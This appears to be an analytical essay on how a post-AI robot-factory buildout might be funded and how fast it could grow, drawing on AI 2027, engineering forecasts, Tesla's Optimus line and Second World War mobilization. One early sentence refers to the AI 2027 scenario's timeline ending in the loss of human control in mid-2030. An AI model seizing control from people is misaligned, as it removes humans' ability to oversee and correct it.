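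Part of the difference comes from trade with the human economy. A note to *AI 2027* predicts that this trade will matter enormously at first, when the robot economy depends on outside supplies and there is plenty of existing equipment to "cannibalize". The human economy would therefore contribute more than investors' new money. But in Binder's model, recycling old capital saves only a few months. *AI 2027* also predicts that doubling times will fall as designs improve, perhaps eventually to weeks, which would explain more of the difference.

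The size of the starting investment is vague, but it greatly affects the timetable. At a one-year doubling time, starting with a tenth as much delays the buildout by 3.3 years, which is longer than the scenario's whole period from the opening of the zones to the end of human control in mid-2030. The doubling time is based on physical comparisons, such as a car factory producing its own weight in cars in less than a year. These comparisons bear on how fast factories might multiply, but not on who would pay for them or how many there would be at the start.

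The investment also depends on politics. On the podcast, Kokotajlo asked the host, Dwarkesh Patel, when robots and factories could keep going without people if superintelligent AI existed in early 2028 and the US president was eager to use it throughout the economy. Patel guessed around 2040, while Kokotajlo expected it to take about one year. Alexander thought an arms race with China would make governments hurry. Without one, he expected the AI systems to stay in their data centers until somebody gave them permission to act. Investors who doubted that permission would come might not invest, even if they believed in the technology.

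### Buying factories with shares

The most explicit funding argument in these texts is that an AI company's high stock-market value lets it buy factories. In its slowdown ending, *AI 2027* puts US production at about a million cars a month and estimates that converting a tenth of the car plants might yield 100,000 robots a month. OpenBrain, the scenario's AI company, begins buying and converting plants in February 2028. A fraction of a percent of its shares is enough to pay for this, according to a note to the passage, and factory owners expect huge profits and are eager to cooperate.

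Alexander made the argument more boldly on the podcast. He said OpenAI was already worth more than all US car companies except Tesla combined, so it could buy all their factories, although this would obviously be a poor use of its money at the time. Kokotajlo has also imagined converting all car factories, according to Rodriguez, who interviewed him.

OpenBrain could, for example, buy car plants without cash by giving their owners new shares worth $50 billion, or 0.5% of its value. Its existing shareholders would then own slightly less of the company, which would now have factories. If the sellers wanted cash, OpenBrain could sell the shares to other investors and pass on the proceeds. Either way, the $50 billion would go to the plants' former owners, and none of it would have to pay for building new factories.

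The purchase transfers ownership of presses, welding arms and power connections but adds none. Once conversion starts, the country makes up to 100,000 fewer cars a month if a tenth of the industry converts. If buyers still want those cars, other producers have to expand.

Buying the plants gives OpenBrain buildings, power connections, trained workers and suppliers without waiting one or two years for a new factory. That could make the plants worth far more to OpenBrain than to a car maker. Even if it paid ten times the price, or $500 billion, in shares, its existing shareholders would give up only about 5% of the company. The claim that a company worth $10 trillion could buy the plants therefore seems sound, as long as its shares keep their value.

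Alexander's version would dilute the buyer's shareholders much more. A company worth $300 billion could buy $250 billion of factories with new shares, but its existing shareholders would be left with only 55% of the combined company.

Converting the plants is harder, because a car plant is equipped with presses and paint shops, while a robot maker needs many small motors, gears, sensors and hands. OpenBrain can use its shares to raise money for the new tools, but toolmakers still have to build them. This spending is part of the seed investment, and *AI 2027* gives no figure for it.

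In Binder's equation, the purchased car factories count as capital that the autonomous sector has on its first day. They would speed up a poorly funded buildout considerably, but would make little difference once Wall Street was investing trillions. Suppose all $50 billion worth of factories can be used immediately, the reproduction rate is 0.6 and the capital-output ratio is 3. The factories then bring the first doubling forward by about 14 months if outside investment is $30 billion a year, but by less than a week if it is $4 trillion a year.

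A high valuation can lead to more machines indirectly. If OpenBrain pays $8 billion for an existing plant that would cost $5 billion to build, other companies have a reason to build plants and sell them. The new machines arrive after the time it takes to build them, provided that toolmakers can supply the equipment. OpenBrain can buy the first plant quickly because it already exists, so the speed of that purchase is a poor guide to how quickly it could buy a hundred.

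Estimates of conversion time also differ. Alexander estimated on the podcast that AI might convert car plants in about one year, three times as fast as American industry switched to bombers in the Second World War, which took about three years. The notes to *AI 2027* make the process about five times as fast as wartime conversion, or roughly seven months by the same three-year baseline. Both estimates assume that AI will be better at organizing suppliers and instructing workers, not that more money will be available. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander gives factory construction times and regulations as examples of what could slow automation. Money can help shorten construction, for example by paying for extra shifts, but it cannot remove either constraint.

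### Robots with thin margins and chips in short supply

Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. A buildout would start much earlier than this milestone, since the first robot factories can still have human workers. Their disagreement is relevant to funding because it concerns how strongly profits will drive the automation of physical work.

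Lee's main example is Starship, a company whose wheeled robots deliver lunch at four miles an hour. He watched them at George Mason University six years before the conversation and thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still far from everywhere. Lee doesn't think they needed any major hardware breakthrough. He says he can't explain exactly why they spread slowly, but suggests a mix of engineering work, repairs, human maintenance and thin profit margins.

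Thin margins slow growth. If a robot costs $5,000 and earns $500 a year after expenses, it takes ten years to pay for a second one, so a company that relies on its own profits can expand its fleet by only 10% a year. If the robot earned $5,000 a year, the fleet could double every year. Outside investors could speed up growth in the first case, but a 10% return would give them little reason to take on the risk of a new business.

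Starship is only one company, though, and it sells a cheap service. Its history shows that a working machine doesn't automatically attract enough money to spread quickly, but it is much weaker evidence about a robot that could do most of a worker's job. In Binder's example, such a robot earns back the price of its body in six weeks, so investors would need little persuading to fund it.

Lee's doubts about durability are a stronger objection to that example. He imagines a robot that must return to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. Binder's payback time excludes repairs, and a $5,000 repair every week would use up all the income from Binder's robot. Robots could become reliable enough, but a forecaster who assumes a payback time of weeks also assumes they already are.

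The interviewer, Clara Collier, said the case for automating chip plants looks much stronger than the case for delivery robots, and cited TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. Lee wasn't sure. He said automation would save the wages of thousands of workers but would be hugely profitable only if the plants then produced much more.

Cotra replied that the gain would come mainly from building more plants, and partly from running each one faster. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can comfortably supply, and she expects the shortage to create strong economic pressure to expand. Collier had added that plans to make chips in the US keep running into a lack of trained workers. If that is the bottleneck, machines that can do those workers' jobs would let production grow.

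In an example with invented figures, a new chip plant would sell $10 billion of chips a year, but a shortage of 500 technicians delays its opening by a year. Automating their work would save perhaps $50 million in wages and also bring forward $10 billion of sales. If the plant were instead waiting for a lithography machine, the same automation would save only the wages. Measured by sales, the incentive to automate is about 200 times larger in the first case, and it is still many times larger if the plant keeps only part of those sales as profit.

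Lee agreed that more chip plants would be profitable but doubted that routine physical work was holding them back. He suspected that most of that work was already automated and that the scarce resource was the detailed knowledge of experienced Taiwanese staff, much of it unwritten. Cotra expected companies to train AI systems on this knowledge because it is valuable, and thought more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error. Lee accepted that companies would work hard on the valuable tasks. Neither offered data on what delays new chip plants, so the size of the incentive remains uncertain.

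High profits in chip making wouldn't automate the whole supply chain behind it. Collier asked about the thousands of components and materials whose makers have less reason to invest in automation. Cotra answered that general-purpose robots could take on many of these jobs without separate research for each. Lee expects specialized machines to do 95% to 99% of a job and companies to hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than building a humanoid robot. If he is right, companies could invest heavily in automation and make good profits for years while still depending on workers at every mine and factory.

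## Engineering estimates that assume money is unlimited

Two engineering estimates of how many robots the world's factories could make assume that funding is no constraint and that buyers would pay for any number of robots. Denain and Rivière suppose that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, and that capital then hardly limits production. They find that the world could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoid robots a year by the end of 2030. Benjamin Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), estimates that converted car plants could make about a billion a year, perhaps within five years. Todd's figure is at least 100 times higher, although neither estimate allows for a shortage of money.

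### From thousands to millions in three years

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world produced about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, close to the 18,000 that Bank of America had predicted, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype*. Output has doubled every six months since 2022, and if it kept doing so, the world would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust this trend because it starts from a few hundred robots, and because most buyers have wanted them for research or marketing, since they can't yet do much useful work. In their scenario, growth slows somewhat, and production reaches about 200,000 a year when the surge in demand arrives.

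The forecast starts with growth rates from past industrial emergencies, which give 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. It then lowers that range to account for how quickly companies could build factories and make parts. In the revised forecast, 1.5 to 3 million a year is clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million is plausible, while more than 15 million would require unusual luck and probably robots with simple hands. These are production rates at the end of 2030. If output grew by a steady percentage from 200,000 to 10 million a year over three years, total production in that period would be only about 7.5 million robots, and less if most of the growth came late.

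Much of 2028 goes into construction because a factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The Chinese figure is based partly on Tesla's Shanghai plant, which made its first trial cars eight months after groundbreaking.

Denain and Rivière use RoboFab, a factory run by the robot maker Agility, to estimate the floor space needed to make 10 million robots a year. RoboFab covers 70,000 square feet and makes 150 to 500 humanoids a year, with a target of 10,000. If Agility reached 60% of that target, the factory would make about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, close to a car plant's 0.1 cars per square foot. At that rate, 10 million robots a year would take around 110 million square feet. Denain and Rivière expect some 40,000 people to build this space and 40,000 to 120,000 to work in it.

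The staffing estimate looks low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people, and at the same ratio of workers to floor space, 110 million square feet would need almost 800,000. Denain and Rivière reasonably expect bigger plants to need fewer workers per robot, but their range assumes at least a sixfold saving. Still, even 800,000 workers would be a small part of the world's factory workforce.

This also makes one of their omissions less serious. They mostly leave out robots that build robots, because they expect the effect to come after companies have deployed many capable machines. While human workers can fill the jobs, replacing them adds little to output. The other omission, superhuman AI management, could matter sooner, because better planning might shorten construction in 2028.

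### The gearbox ceiling

An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer, or precision gearbox, slows the rotation and increases the force, so a small motor can lift a heavy leg. A humanoid robot typically has 20 to 40 reducers.

The reference robot in the study uses six planetary gearboxes, which suit heavily loaded joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal gearboxes a year. Either supply would be enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year, about 30 times the number built in 2025, even if no other industry used any. Most other parts are far more plentiful. A million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of the cameras that companies make each year.

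Denain and Rivière expect the ceiling to rise quickly because gearboxes are much easier to make than chips. Their tolerances are in micrometers, and the factories don't need clean rooms. Suppliers' existing plans imply about four times the present output by 2030, enough for 2 million humanoids. The "clearly achievable" range therefore requires little more than those plans. The plausible range assumes a surge in demand that raises gearbox output 10 to 30 times.

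The gearbox supply leaves less slack than it seems to, because Denain and Rivière calculate the ceiling for each kind of robot as if that kind could have all the gearboxes. They also expect 8 to 15 million four-legged robots a year by the end of 2030, and by their figures each one uses four planetary gearboxes. Ten million humanoids and ten million four-legged robots would together need 100 million gearboxes, or 33 times current output.

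Dexterous hands would tighten the limit further. Tesla's Optimus has roughly 50 actuators (motorized joints) per hand. If most makers copied this design, each robot could need at least three times as many gearboxes. Denain and Rivière are unsure how much this matters, since warehouse work doesn't require such hands and good software has let robots do precise work with simple grippers. But a buildout also needs robots that can assemble motors and repair machines, and it isn't obvious that simple grippers could do that work.

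### A billion robots from car plants

Todd, a co-founder of the careers group 80,000 Hours, estimates how many robots converted car plants could make by comparing the weight of robots and cars. The world makes about 90 million cars a year at roughly 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. If the converted plants produced half that weight in robots of about 80 kg each, they would make about 840 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion.

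Todd presents five years as an order-of-magnitude estimate and adds that it could take much longer. The estimate depends on successfully converting car plants. Without them, production would have to grow from 10,000 a year to a billion a year in new factories. That would take 17 years if output doubled annually, as Tesla's car production did in many years, or 44 years at 30% annual growth, a pace that many large companies have sustained.

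Todd's converted plants would make about a billion humanoids a year. Morgan Stanley expects a little over a billion to exist in 2050, according to IEEE Spectrum.

### Where the factor of a hundred comes from

Todd's five-year figure also leaves out superhuman AI, so that can't explain the gap. He guesses separately that AI could make the expansion two to ten times faster than any in the past. Forethought puts the gain from AI-directed human labor at about tenfold within a few years. Even if all of that gain reached robot factories by the end of 2030, Denain and Rivière's plausible range would rise only to 50 to 100 million a year.

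Much of the gap comes from the deadlines. Denain and Rivière stop after three years, whereas Todd allows up to five. Production must roughly triple or quadruple each year to rise from 200,000 to between 5 and 10 million a year in three years. Two more years at the same pace would bring it to between 40 and 140 million. That would reduce the hundredfold gap to between 7-fold and 23-fold, though growth might well slow as the industry got larger.

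The rest depends mainly on whether weight or floor space better measures a car plant. If all the world's car plants switched to robots at RoboFab's assumed density, they would make about 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. Todd gets about nine robots for each car the plants now make, compared with about one using the floor-space method.

Weight seems the worse measure, because much of a car's weight is in large metal parts that a press can form in seconds, and a robot has few of those. A reader of Todd's original post objected that the factory is rarely the bottleneck anyway. Car plants depend on layers of suppliers, and the reader expected precision parts and the calibration of each finished robot to hold production back for 20 years. A billion robots with six planetary gearboxes each would need 6 billion gearboxes, about 2,000 times what the world makes now. Todd accepts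 that some part, such as a sensor, could become the bottleneck, but he doesn't estimate when.

The reader's estimate of 20 years may be too pessimistic because it assumes such machines are still built by hand in laboratories. The robot maker Figure reports that its factory has shown it can finish one robot per hour.

Tesla is now running something close to a direct test. Tesla's *Q1 2026 Update* (2026) announced a line designed to make a million Optimus robots a year, replacing the Model S and Model X lines at its plant in Fremont, California. The same space used to produce about 40,000 cars a year, according to Digital Today. That is 25 robots per car, an even more optimistic ratio than Todd's. The comparison favors the robot line because it sets planned robot capacity against actual car production. At Todd's ratio the space would produce about 375,000 robots a year, and at RoboFab's density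 about 36,000.

The Fremont results so far are inconclusive. Tesla reported in October 2026 that production had begun, but Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) notes that the company has published no count of finished robots. ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026) gives Tesla's target as 20,000 a week by the end of 2027. That is five times what Denain and Rivière's trend gives for the whole world at that date, and twice what today's gearbox makers could supply. Tesla also has a poor record with such targets. According to Electrek, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said in January 2025 that it would build 10,000 robots that year, and admitted a year later that none were doing useful work.

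### What the robots would cost

Neither estimate includes a total cost, but multiplication gives a rough one. The table below shows the results for the robots alone, using US GDP of $30 trillion and world output of about $105 trillion.

| Robots a year | Price each | Yearly cost | Share of US GDP | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million | $30,000 | $90 billion | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | $30,000 | $300 billion | 1% | 0.3% |
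| 10 million | $100,000 | $1 trillion | 3% | 1% |
| 1 billion | $2,500 | $2.5 trillion | 8% | 2% |
| 1 billion | $10,000 | $10 trillion | 33% | 10% |
| 1 billion | $43,000 | $43 trillion | 143% | 41% |

Binder's price of $30,000 is in line with what some makers advertise. TechRadar's *'They're building each other'* reports that 1X is taking orders for its Neo home robot at $20,000. Musk has mentioned a similar price for Optimus, though iProfesional's *Así es el plan de Tesla para producir robots humanoides* describes that figure as unconfirmed. A robot that could do most manual jobs might cost more, especially while buyers were competing for scarce gearboxes.

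Todd starts from today's price of about $100,000 per robot and assumes that costs fall by 20% each time production doubles, as they did for solar panels. A thousandfold increase in production, to 10 million robots a year, would cut the price to about $10,000. If the same rule held up to a billion a year, the price would be about $2,500. But Todd cites declines of 5% to 40% in other industries, and at 5% a robot would still cost about $43,000 at that volume.

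Factories would add a large one-time cost. AutoSpies' *Tesla Targets Production Of 10 Million Optimus Robots Annually* (2026) reports from permit documents that Tesla wants to add 5.2 million square feet at its Texas site for $5 billion to $10 billion. At the density Denain and Rivière assume, making 10 million robots a year would take 110 million square feet, which would cost roughly $105 billion to $210 billion at Tesla's cost per square foot. Tesla hopes to make that many robots at the Texas site alone, which would require about 20 times as many robots per square foot. If it succeeds, factory buildings will be a minor expense. Gearbox plants and other suppliers would cost extra in either case.

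Each robot also needs computing and power. Computing for a robot that works nonstop costs about $14,000 by Binder's figures, which adds $140 billion a year for 10 million robots and $14 trillion for a billion. Todd gives Optimus's power use as 0.3 kilowatts, so 10 million robots would draw 3 gigawatts, about the output of three large nuclear reactors. A billion would draw 300 gigawatts, more than half of average US electricity use, and each further year of production would add the same amount.

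Assuming unlimited money makes fairly little difference to the smaller estimate. Robots and computing for 10 million units a year would cost about $440 billion, or 0.4% of world output, and investors have financed larger things. For a billion units a year, they would cost $24 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. Economic growth from robots already at work would pay for part of that. But someone would have to commit trillions of dollars before most of those robots existed, so Todd's date depends as much on funding as on car plants.

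### Delays that money shortens

Extra money helps most where companies can do the same work in many places at once. An assembly line that finishes one robot an hour makes about 8,800 a year if it never stops, so making 10 million robots in a year would take more than 1,100 such lines. A company with enough funds can order them all at once instead of waiting for the first to earn a profit. Each line still takes as long to build, or longer if so many buyers order at once that toolmakers and construction crews fall behind.

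Money can also buy existing plants. Denain and Rivière estimate that refitting a US car plant takes 6 to 10 months, much less time than building a new one. Ford converted its 3-million-square-foot Louisville plant to electric cars in 8 to 10 months. In China, buying old factories saves little time because building new ones is almost as fast as refitting.

Tesla's Fremont factory is an example of such a conversion. The last Model S and Model X left the line in early May 2026, and by late October Tesla was making its first production robots. The Russian-language report *Tesla запустила серийное производство человекоподобных роботов Optimus в Калифорнии* (2026) says that clearing out the old lines took 46 days and lists limits on rare-earth magnets from China among the unsolved problems. Paying more does little to relieve that shortage if a government is restricting the supply.

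Suppliers will expand faster if someone else takes the risk. A gearbox maker that doubts the boom will last has little reason to expand tenfold, but a robot company with plenty of cash can pay in advance or promise to buy the output for several years. Denain and Rivière's 10- to 30-fold increase probably requires such deals, since suppliers currently plan a fourfold increase.

### Delays that money barely touches

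Qualifying a machine, which means running and adjusting it until nearly every part comes out right, takes longer than installing it. Figure calls yield and cycle times the largest challenge in expanding its production. It also had to qualify hundreds of suppliers to keep bad parts out. Extra engineers can work on several machines at once, but the test runs on each machine have to happen in order, because each run's results determine what to change before the next.

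Musk made a similar point on Tesla's earnings call in April, according to the transcript in Alvarez's *FULL TRANSCRIPT* (2026). Optimus has about 10,000 unique items, and production can rise only as fast as the slowest of them. If, for example, each item independently had a 99.99% chance of being ready on time, the chance that all 10,000 were ready would be only 37%. Spending on second suppliers and spare designs can improve these odds, but a single late part still delays every robot.

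Durability tests are also slow, because engineers can speed up wear in a laboratory only to a degree, and Tesla wants to be sure that a robot doesn't wear out after a month. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that the hands and custom gears still need work and that parts of the design are still changing. Most of the Fremont line is in place, yet Musk expects it to take at least another year to reach full speed. Tesla had $44.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of March, so a lack of funds probably doesn't explain the delay.

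If qualifying the first plants took a year longer than Denain and Rivière allow, and production then grew at the same pace, the world would be making about 1.7 to 2.7 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030 instead of 5 to 10 million.

Doubling the money spent on worker training also doesn't make people learn twice as fast, but training may not delay the buildout much. Denain and Rivière expect most factory jobs to need only modest skills, so companies could train people while the factories are being built. The experienced machinists and toolmakers whom gearbox plants need are probably a harder case, because every supplier would want to hire them in the same year.

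More money would help with part of Tesla's training problem. The company plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots that practice tasks and collect data for its AI, and a larger budget would pay for more of them.

Both estimates omit grid connections. A large new plant may have to wait behind other customers for the utility to study its demand and build lines and substations. Developers can partly avoid this delay by paying for on-site generators or large batteries, which Tesla markets to projects facing grid constraints. A converted car plant already has a connection, but the robots will still need power wherever they work.

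## State funding and the record of wartime mobilization

Denain and Rivière took their growth rates for robots mostly from wars, when governments paid for factories and told companies what to make. The largest such case, the United States in the Second World War, gives a rough upper limit on how fast a state can redirect a market economy, although the public accepted the sacrifices only because of an enemy attack.

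### Who paid for the war

Military spending rose from less than 2% of GDP to 37% in three years, according to Labonte's *Financing Issues and Economic Effects of American Wars* (2004), a report for the US Congress. The table shows federal figures as shares of GDP by fiscal year, which then ran from July to June.

| Fiscal year | Military spending | Other spending, without interest | Tax revenue | Deficit |
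|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 1.7% | 7.2% | 6.8% | 3.0% |
| 1941 | 5.6% | 5.6% | 7.6% | 4.3% |
| 1942 | 17.8% | 5.9% | 10.1% | 14.2% |
| 1943 | 37.0% | 5.8% | 13.3% | 30.3% |
| 1944 | 37.9% | 4.7% | 20.9% | 22.8% |
| 1945 | 37.5% | 3.0% | 20.4% | 21.5% |
| 1946 | 19.2% | 3.8% | 17.6% | 7.2% |

The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020) puts the peak a little higher, at more than 40% of GDP in 1943 and 1944.

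Taxes paid for $136.8 billion of the war's $304 billion cost, or 45%, according to Christopher Tassava's overview of the American war economy. The number of people who owed federal tax rose from 4 million in 1939 to 43 million in 1945. The government borrowed the rest, about a quarter of it by selling small savings bonds to private citizens. The Federal Reserve bought government bonds with newly created money, which kept interest rates low.

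New money would normally have pushed up prices, so the government fixed prices and rationed goods. Families earned more but found little to buy, so they saved more. Inflation averaged 3.5% a year under the strictest controls, then jumped to an annual rate of 28% in the six months after they ended. Savers therefore paid part of the cost after the war, as inflation reduced the value of their bonds.

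Borrowing on the scale of World War II would be harder today. The deficits of 1941 to 1945 add up to roughly one year's GDP and brought the debt held by the public to 108.6% of GDP in 1946. That debt is already about 100% of GDP today. The wartime government could also draw on idle workers, because unemployment was 14.6% in 1940. A robot buildout might have a similar reserve if AI had put many office workers out of a job, but otherwise it would have to hire people away from other work.

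### Converting the factories

In 1940 and 1941 the government had money to spend, but many companies did not want to build war plants. They expected the Depression to return and leave them with useless factories, as EBSCO's *United States Begins Mobilization for World War II* explains. The government offered low-interest loans and let companies write off the cost of a new defense plant against tax over five years.

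The US government also built plants itself. Its Defense Plant Corporation financed facilities that made 71% of the country's aircraft and aircraft engines and 96% of its synthetic rubber. By the end of the war, the corporation owned 10% to 12% of American industrial capacity, according to the journal American Affairs.

Car makers had a boom year in 1941 and were reluctant to convert more plants to war production. After the attack on Pearl Harbor that December, the government stopped civilian car production. Americans bought an average of 3.3 million cars a year before the war and 139 in 1943, according to San Jose State University. The shutdown left about 250,000 workers in the Detroit area facing layoffs while companies retooled their assembly lines, according to Defense Media Network's *Automobile Factories Switched to War Production as America Entered World War II*.

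According to Wanek's *Arsenal in Transition* (2026), weapons production grew modestly in the first half of 1942 and then very quickly. The car companies did not contribute much to aircraft production until 1943. Military output peaked at the end of that year, two years after Pearl Harbor and about three and a half years after the first big expansion program. If the wartime buildup is measured from Pearl Harbor, Alexander's one-year estimate for robot conversion requires AI to be twice as fast as wartime managers, rather than three times as fast.

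Small early contracts saved a lot of time. From 1938, Congress paid for "educational orders", under which a company worked out how to mass-produce a weapon before the army needed large numbers. The gun maker Winchester estimated that one of these orders let it start full production of the M1 rifle a year sooner.

Even with full wartime powers, the U.S. government could not buy more than the economy could make. Roosevelt's goals for 1942 would have cost $50 billion to $55 billion, while a government study had estimated the feasible maximum at $40 billion to $45 billion. For 1943 the military asked for $110 billion and had to accept about $80 billion. Officials then allocated steel, aluminum and copper directly, because money no longer determined who could get them.

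Much of the growth in weapons production came from redirecting materials. Between 1939 and 1943, munitions output rose 38-fold and aircraft output 28-fold, while steel output only doubled. A government could redirect materials in the same way to fill converted car plants with robots, since robots need little metal. But it would eventually have to make more steel to keep building the power stations and mines of a growing robot economy.

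The economic historian Alexander Field (2023) argues in *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* that conversion also caused productivity in American manufacturing to fall sharply between 1941 and 1945, even though workers got much better at making each weapon. Companies had to scrap specialized tools, install new ones and learn to make unfamiliar products. His claim contradicts the usual account, and Labonte warns that economic statistics from the war are highly questionable. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would apply to a car plant that switched to making robots.

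### Growth before and after a shock

Denain and Rivière compare how much production multiplied each year before and after a sudden rise in demand. A multiplier of 2 means output doubled every year. The last two columns below follow from their figures.

| Case | Before | After | After divided by before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 8 months |
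| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 | 5 months |
| Drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 | 30 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |

Denain and Rivière conclude that a shock speeds up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases, which exclude rubber and drones. They label the drone figures as world production of first-person-view drones, the small kind that a pilot steers through an onboard camera, and report that makers went from artisan workshops to more than 2 million a year. A multiplier of 1.32 seems far too low for that increase. It is close to their growth rate for all the world's drones, so it may describe the whole market.

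The humanoid robot forecast starts from a trend in which output doubles every nine months, or grows about 2.5-fold a year. The wartime factors raise this annual multiple to between 3.5 and 5.5. After three years, an output of 200,000 a year would become roughly 9 million to 34 million, which explains the forecast's initial range. The drone factor would give about 5 million and the rubber factor more than 300 million, so the result depends heavily on which cases are chosen.

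The top of their range also requires robot output to multiply faster than anything in the table. If output instead grew as fast as wartime plane and tank production, by a factor of 1.9 to 4.5 a year, it would rise from 200,000 robots to between 1.4 million and 18 million. That is close to Denain and Rivière's lower forecast, which allows for factories and gearboxes, and it seems the safer reading of the history.

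These cases suggest that a government with a working design and existing factories can double output every six to twelve months or so for several years. They are much weaker evidence about a machine that doesn't work yet. Tanks and fighter planes already worked in 1940, and their buyers replaced them as the enemy destroyed them, whereas a robot has to be reliable enough to earn back its cost.

The sample also consists mostly of successes, but some mobilizations went badly. *Industrial Mobilization* notes that the United States mobilized its industry so ineptly for the First World War that its forces relied largely on French and British munitions. The country had entered the war 32 months after the fighting began, when American companies were already arming the French and British.

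### Why rubber took four years

Synthetic rubber has the fastest growth in the table, but Denain and Rivière also note that the industry took four years to build. Both can be true because output started from almost nothing. Output that multiplies by 4.65 each year grows more than 460-fold in four years, and most of the increase comes in the last year.

Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut the United States off from 97% of its natural rubber. Officials had warned Roosevelt in September 1940 that a synthetic rubber plant would take 18 months to build, and by November they had a plan based on a Standard Oil design. But Jesse Jones, who controlled the federal lending agencies, doubted that the country needed it. He cancelled the program in February 1941 to avoid wasting money on expensive plants, and agreed to a smaller one that May only under pressure.

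The main ingredient of synthetic rubber was butadiene, a gas with no other commercial use, so there was no existing industry to convert. At the time of Pearl Harbor, construction had not begun on any butadiene plant. The government then raised its target for rubber from 40,000 tons a year to 400,000 within weeks, and to 845,000 by September 1942. The first butadiene plant opened in February 1943.

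The planners had also chosen a difficult method. Standard Oil wanted to make butadiene from petroleum, by a process that nobody had tested on a large scale, and the biggest petroleum plants did not open until 1944. Plants that used alcohol were simpler, and the government could supply them by ordering whiskey distillers to switch to industrial alcohol. Field finds that the alcohol plants, which were not in the original plan, had produced three-quarters of all butadiene by June 1944.

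More than a year of the delay came from hesitation, another 14 months from building the first plants, and most of the rest from an untested process. If Jones had approved the plan in November 1940 and the 18-month estimate was right, the first plants would have opened in the spring of 1942, about nine months earlier than they did. Spending more money once the war had begun could not recover those months.

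Companies already know how to make robot gearboxes, so these resemble the alcohol plants. Durable robot hands are closer to butadiene from petroleum, because engineers have yet to find a design that lasts. A state could pay for dozens of hand factories and still have to wait for that design.

Rubber also shows the value of a stockpile. The United States made about 3 billion pounds of synthetic rubber during the war. At 1940 prices, the same amount of natural rubber would have cost about $600 million, or 0.2% of the cost of the war. That figure excludes storage and the price increase that such a large order would surely have caused. Still, a government that expected a robot buildout could buy gearboxes, magnets and transformers in advance for a tiny share of GDP, provided that designs did not change too much in the meantime.

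### State money in peacetime

Current state programs for AI and related industries are much smaller than wartime budgets, and none of the large ones below is specifically for robot factories.

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $52.7 billion over five years, mostly for chip plants. That is about 0.04% of GDP a year. In March 2025, China's planning agency announced a venture fund for fields such as AI, robotics and quantum technology. It expected the fund to attract nearly 1 trillion yuan (about $138 billion) over 20 years, which is also about 0.04% of GDP a year. China supports industry in many other ways, including cheap loans and land from local governments, so the fund is only a small part of what the state could direct toward robots.

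Japan's government promised more than 10 trillion yen, about $65 billion, for AI and chips by fiscal 2030. That is nearly a quarter of a percent of Japanese GDP a year, several times the American or Chinese share.

Larger announcements tend to include money that the state does not control. In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilize €200 billion, but companies and investors pledged €150 billion of that. The plan includes a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, which are large computing centers rather than factories.

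The Gulf states have announced the largest sums relative to their economies. In March 2025 the White House said the United Arab Emirates had committed to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, in AI infrastructure, chips, energy and manufacturing. Spread evenly, that would be about a quarter of the Emirates' GDP a year. A small country with large oil savings could invest heavily abroad, but it is hard to believe that it would invest a wartime share of GDP for ten years without a record of actual payments.

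Even firm commitments take time to turn into spending. In November 2024 the US government awarded the chip maker Intel up to $7.9 billion for its plants. By August 2025 Intel had received $2.2 billion, and the government then decided to take shares in return for the rest. Governments often pay such grants in stages, as companies finish parts of the work. This protects taxpayers, but the company must find the money first.

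### Would authoritarian states build faster?

In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill argue that authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial buildout. They consider whether such a regime could lose the race to build human-level AI and still win the race to industrial dominance. Winning the industrial race could bring a military advantage, since they think an economy that reached twice its rival's GDP might gain the equivalent of 30 years of technological progress.

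The growth models give some support to the idea that an authoritarian government could expand industry faster. In these models, an economy that saves more doubles in size sooner, and a government that doesn't face elections could raise saving by holding down consumption. It could also override objections to new power lines and order car plants to switch to other products. The United States did all of this in 1942, but only after it was attacked, and an authoritarian government might not have to wait for an attack.

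The war also provides evidence against a lasting authoritarian advantage. A democracy put 37% of its GDP into the military, and its tank production accelerated more than the Soviet Union's. The tank comparison is weak, because the Soviet Union was losing factories to an invasion at the time. But voters will accept enormous sacrifices when they feel threatened. The authoritarian advantage would therefore be largest if democracies treated the buildout as ordinary business while an authoritarian rival treated it as an emergency.

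Wasted investment could cancel the benefit of a high savings rate. If a state invests half of its output but puts two-fifths of that into plants nobody needs, its useful investment is 30% of output, the same as a country that invests 30% well. Concentrated power makes large mistakes more likely. Jones was a successful banker with a reputation for honesty, and his one mistaken judgment delayed an entire industry. In a country with many independent investors, somebody else might have funded it, although in this case private companies also refused to risk their own money.

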